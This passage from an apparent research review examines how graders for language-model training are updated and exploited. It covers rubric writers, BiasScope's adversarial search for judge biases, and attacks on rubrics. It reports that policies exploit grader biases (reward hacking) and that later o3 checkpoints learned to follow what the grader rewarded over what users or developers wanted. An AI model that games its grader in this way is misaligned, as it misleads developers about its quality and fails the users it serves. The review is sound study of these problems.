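Of these graders, DynamicRubric produced the best policy and used the most GPU-hours, though it needed less hardware at any one time than the large reward models. The benchmark scores are described only as win rates, so longer answers may account for part of the gain.

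A further test compared an updated grader with an outdated one in a second round of training. The policy improved on all four writing and chat benchmarks with a rubric writer retrained on its new answers, and improved less with the old writer. This is the most direct evidence that updating a grader helps, but it covers only that round. Tencent has since deployed a policy trained this way in WeChat's search, where it answers tens of millions of requests a day. The company reports more searches, more time spent and more positive user behaviour, without giving figures. These results measure engagement, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that a policy can win users' approval while its answers get worse.

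Other systems change the timing of the updates. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the rubric writer and the policy against each other within every step, on the grounds that less frequent updates can't follow the policy closely enough. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) chooses what to train for each group of answers. If a rubric fails to separate answers that really differ, the group is used to train the rubric writer, and if the answers are nearly identical, the policy doesn't learn from them. EvoRubrics is presented as able to learn without outside supervision, which would save the expense of providing it, but the reversed verdicts in the DynamicRubric example show the danger of having no outside reference for which answers are better.

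### Searching for biases nobody has listed

An update to a grader can fix only the faults that a person or model has noticed. BiasScope, by Lai and colleagues, looks for unnoticed biases by having a language model rewrite wrong answers to expose them. Each newly confirmed bias guides the next round of rewriting, for up to four rounds.

The biases that Lai and colleagues found raised judges' error rates by an average of 7 percentage points, and by 11 on maths questions. They also turned the results into training pairs, and judges trained on these pairs with DPO became less biased. This is a form of adversarial training, in which a grader learns from examples designed to fool it.

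Lai and colleagues found the full search too expensive to run on closed models, so they ran it on open judges with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used the results to build a harder test for stronger judges, and four of the five they tried did no better than guessing. The search also starts from existing answers rewritten by another model, so a policy in training may find different faults or never exploit the ones the search finds.

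### Do stronger models make better graders?

BiasScope found fewer biases in the stronger Qwen2.5 judges: 48 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 27 in the 7-billion one and 19 in the 14-billion one. But the biases it found in the largest judge raised that judge's error rate by 10 points, compared with 4.5 points for the smallest. The smallest judge was already close to guessing, so it had less accuracy to lose.

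Stronger models also write rubrics that are harder to exploit. In tests by Qin and colleagues on questions that the evidence can't settle, attacks succeeded against 8% to 15% of rubrics from leading models, 17% to 18% of those from mid-range models and 26% of those from the smallest. Claude Opus 5, whose rubrics were exploited least often, also wrote the attacks and checked the results, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

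The Nemotron result shows the risk of choosing a grader by its accuracy. Nemotron was by far the most accurate grader on RM-Bench, yet the policy trained with it did worse on AlpacaEval than it had before that training. The policy may have exploited the grader, or the grader's preferences may have differed from those of the benchmark's judge. Either way, the grader's accuracy on fixed answers did not predict the policy's performance, and the same was true of the reasoning judges.

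Models are much weaker graders when quality is a matter of expert judgment and can't be checked quickly. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models and found that two scored near chance and one scored below it.

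With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the newer models may be no worse than the older one. But their scores show no sign of improvement, even though models improved greatly at mathematics and programming that year. Developers use AI for a growing share of their research, so it is harmful for graders to lag behind here.

### Policies that learn to please any grader

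Updating a grader removes particular exploits, but it may not help if a policy has learned the more general habit of working out what its grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this habit in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run without safety training, taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, and observed which it followed. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader rewarded.

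The result is evidence of a general tendency because the preferences attributed to the grader were new to the model, so it couldn't have just been repeating a behavior it had already learned. But the result comes from one run, and the researchers created the conflict themselves. Safety training might weaken the tendency.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical account of why such traits spread. Its framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a policy trains in ten environments, each with a different exploitable bias. Adding headings might raise the score in only one of them, so training reinforces that habit a tenth of the time, whereas working out what the grader rewards raises the score in all ten.

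Changing graders often makes old exploits less effective, but if the prediction is right, it could also favor a policy that can adapt to whatever grader comes next. Neither study tested this directly, and a policy would gain little from this ability if the grader were hard to exploit by any method.

### Is it an arms race?

EvoRubrics works like an arms race, since the rubric writer and the policy adapt to each other throughout training. DynamicRubric is less like an arms race because, although both models adapt, the rubric writer is rewarded for telling answers apart and ranking them correctly, which also helps the policy learn.

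Most of the reward hacking documented in research arose with a fixed grader. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues and in CHERRL, only the policy adapted, exploiting faults the grader already had. A fixed grader's faults are finite, and a developer can look for them before training or stop the run when a reference grader's score begins to fall.

Developers decide how graders change between training runs. Some reward models now penalise length, probably because developers overcorrected, and no policy forced that change. Developers can also withdraw a policy, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, or drop a reward signal that causes trouble. A fix that nobody tested in training can shift optimisation pressure from one bias to another, which may look like an arms race.

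Graders can keep pace most easily where a developer can check answers directly. If a model's answer to a sum is checked against an answer key, flattery or extra length won't make a wrong answer count as right. Partial checks are easier to exploit. In the study by Wen and colleagues, some faulty programs passed every test their evaluators wrote. Even so, a developer can add more tests without having to guess what a judge prefers.

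Graders can keep pace for a while if developers keep updating them and checking them against something outside the training loop. The published tests of updated graders cover too few rounds to show how long this lasts. An outside check is hardest to find for work such as research proposals, where the best available graders are experts, who are too few to score every answer.
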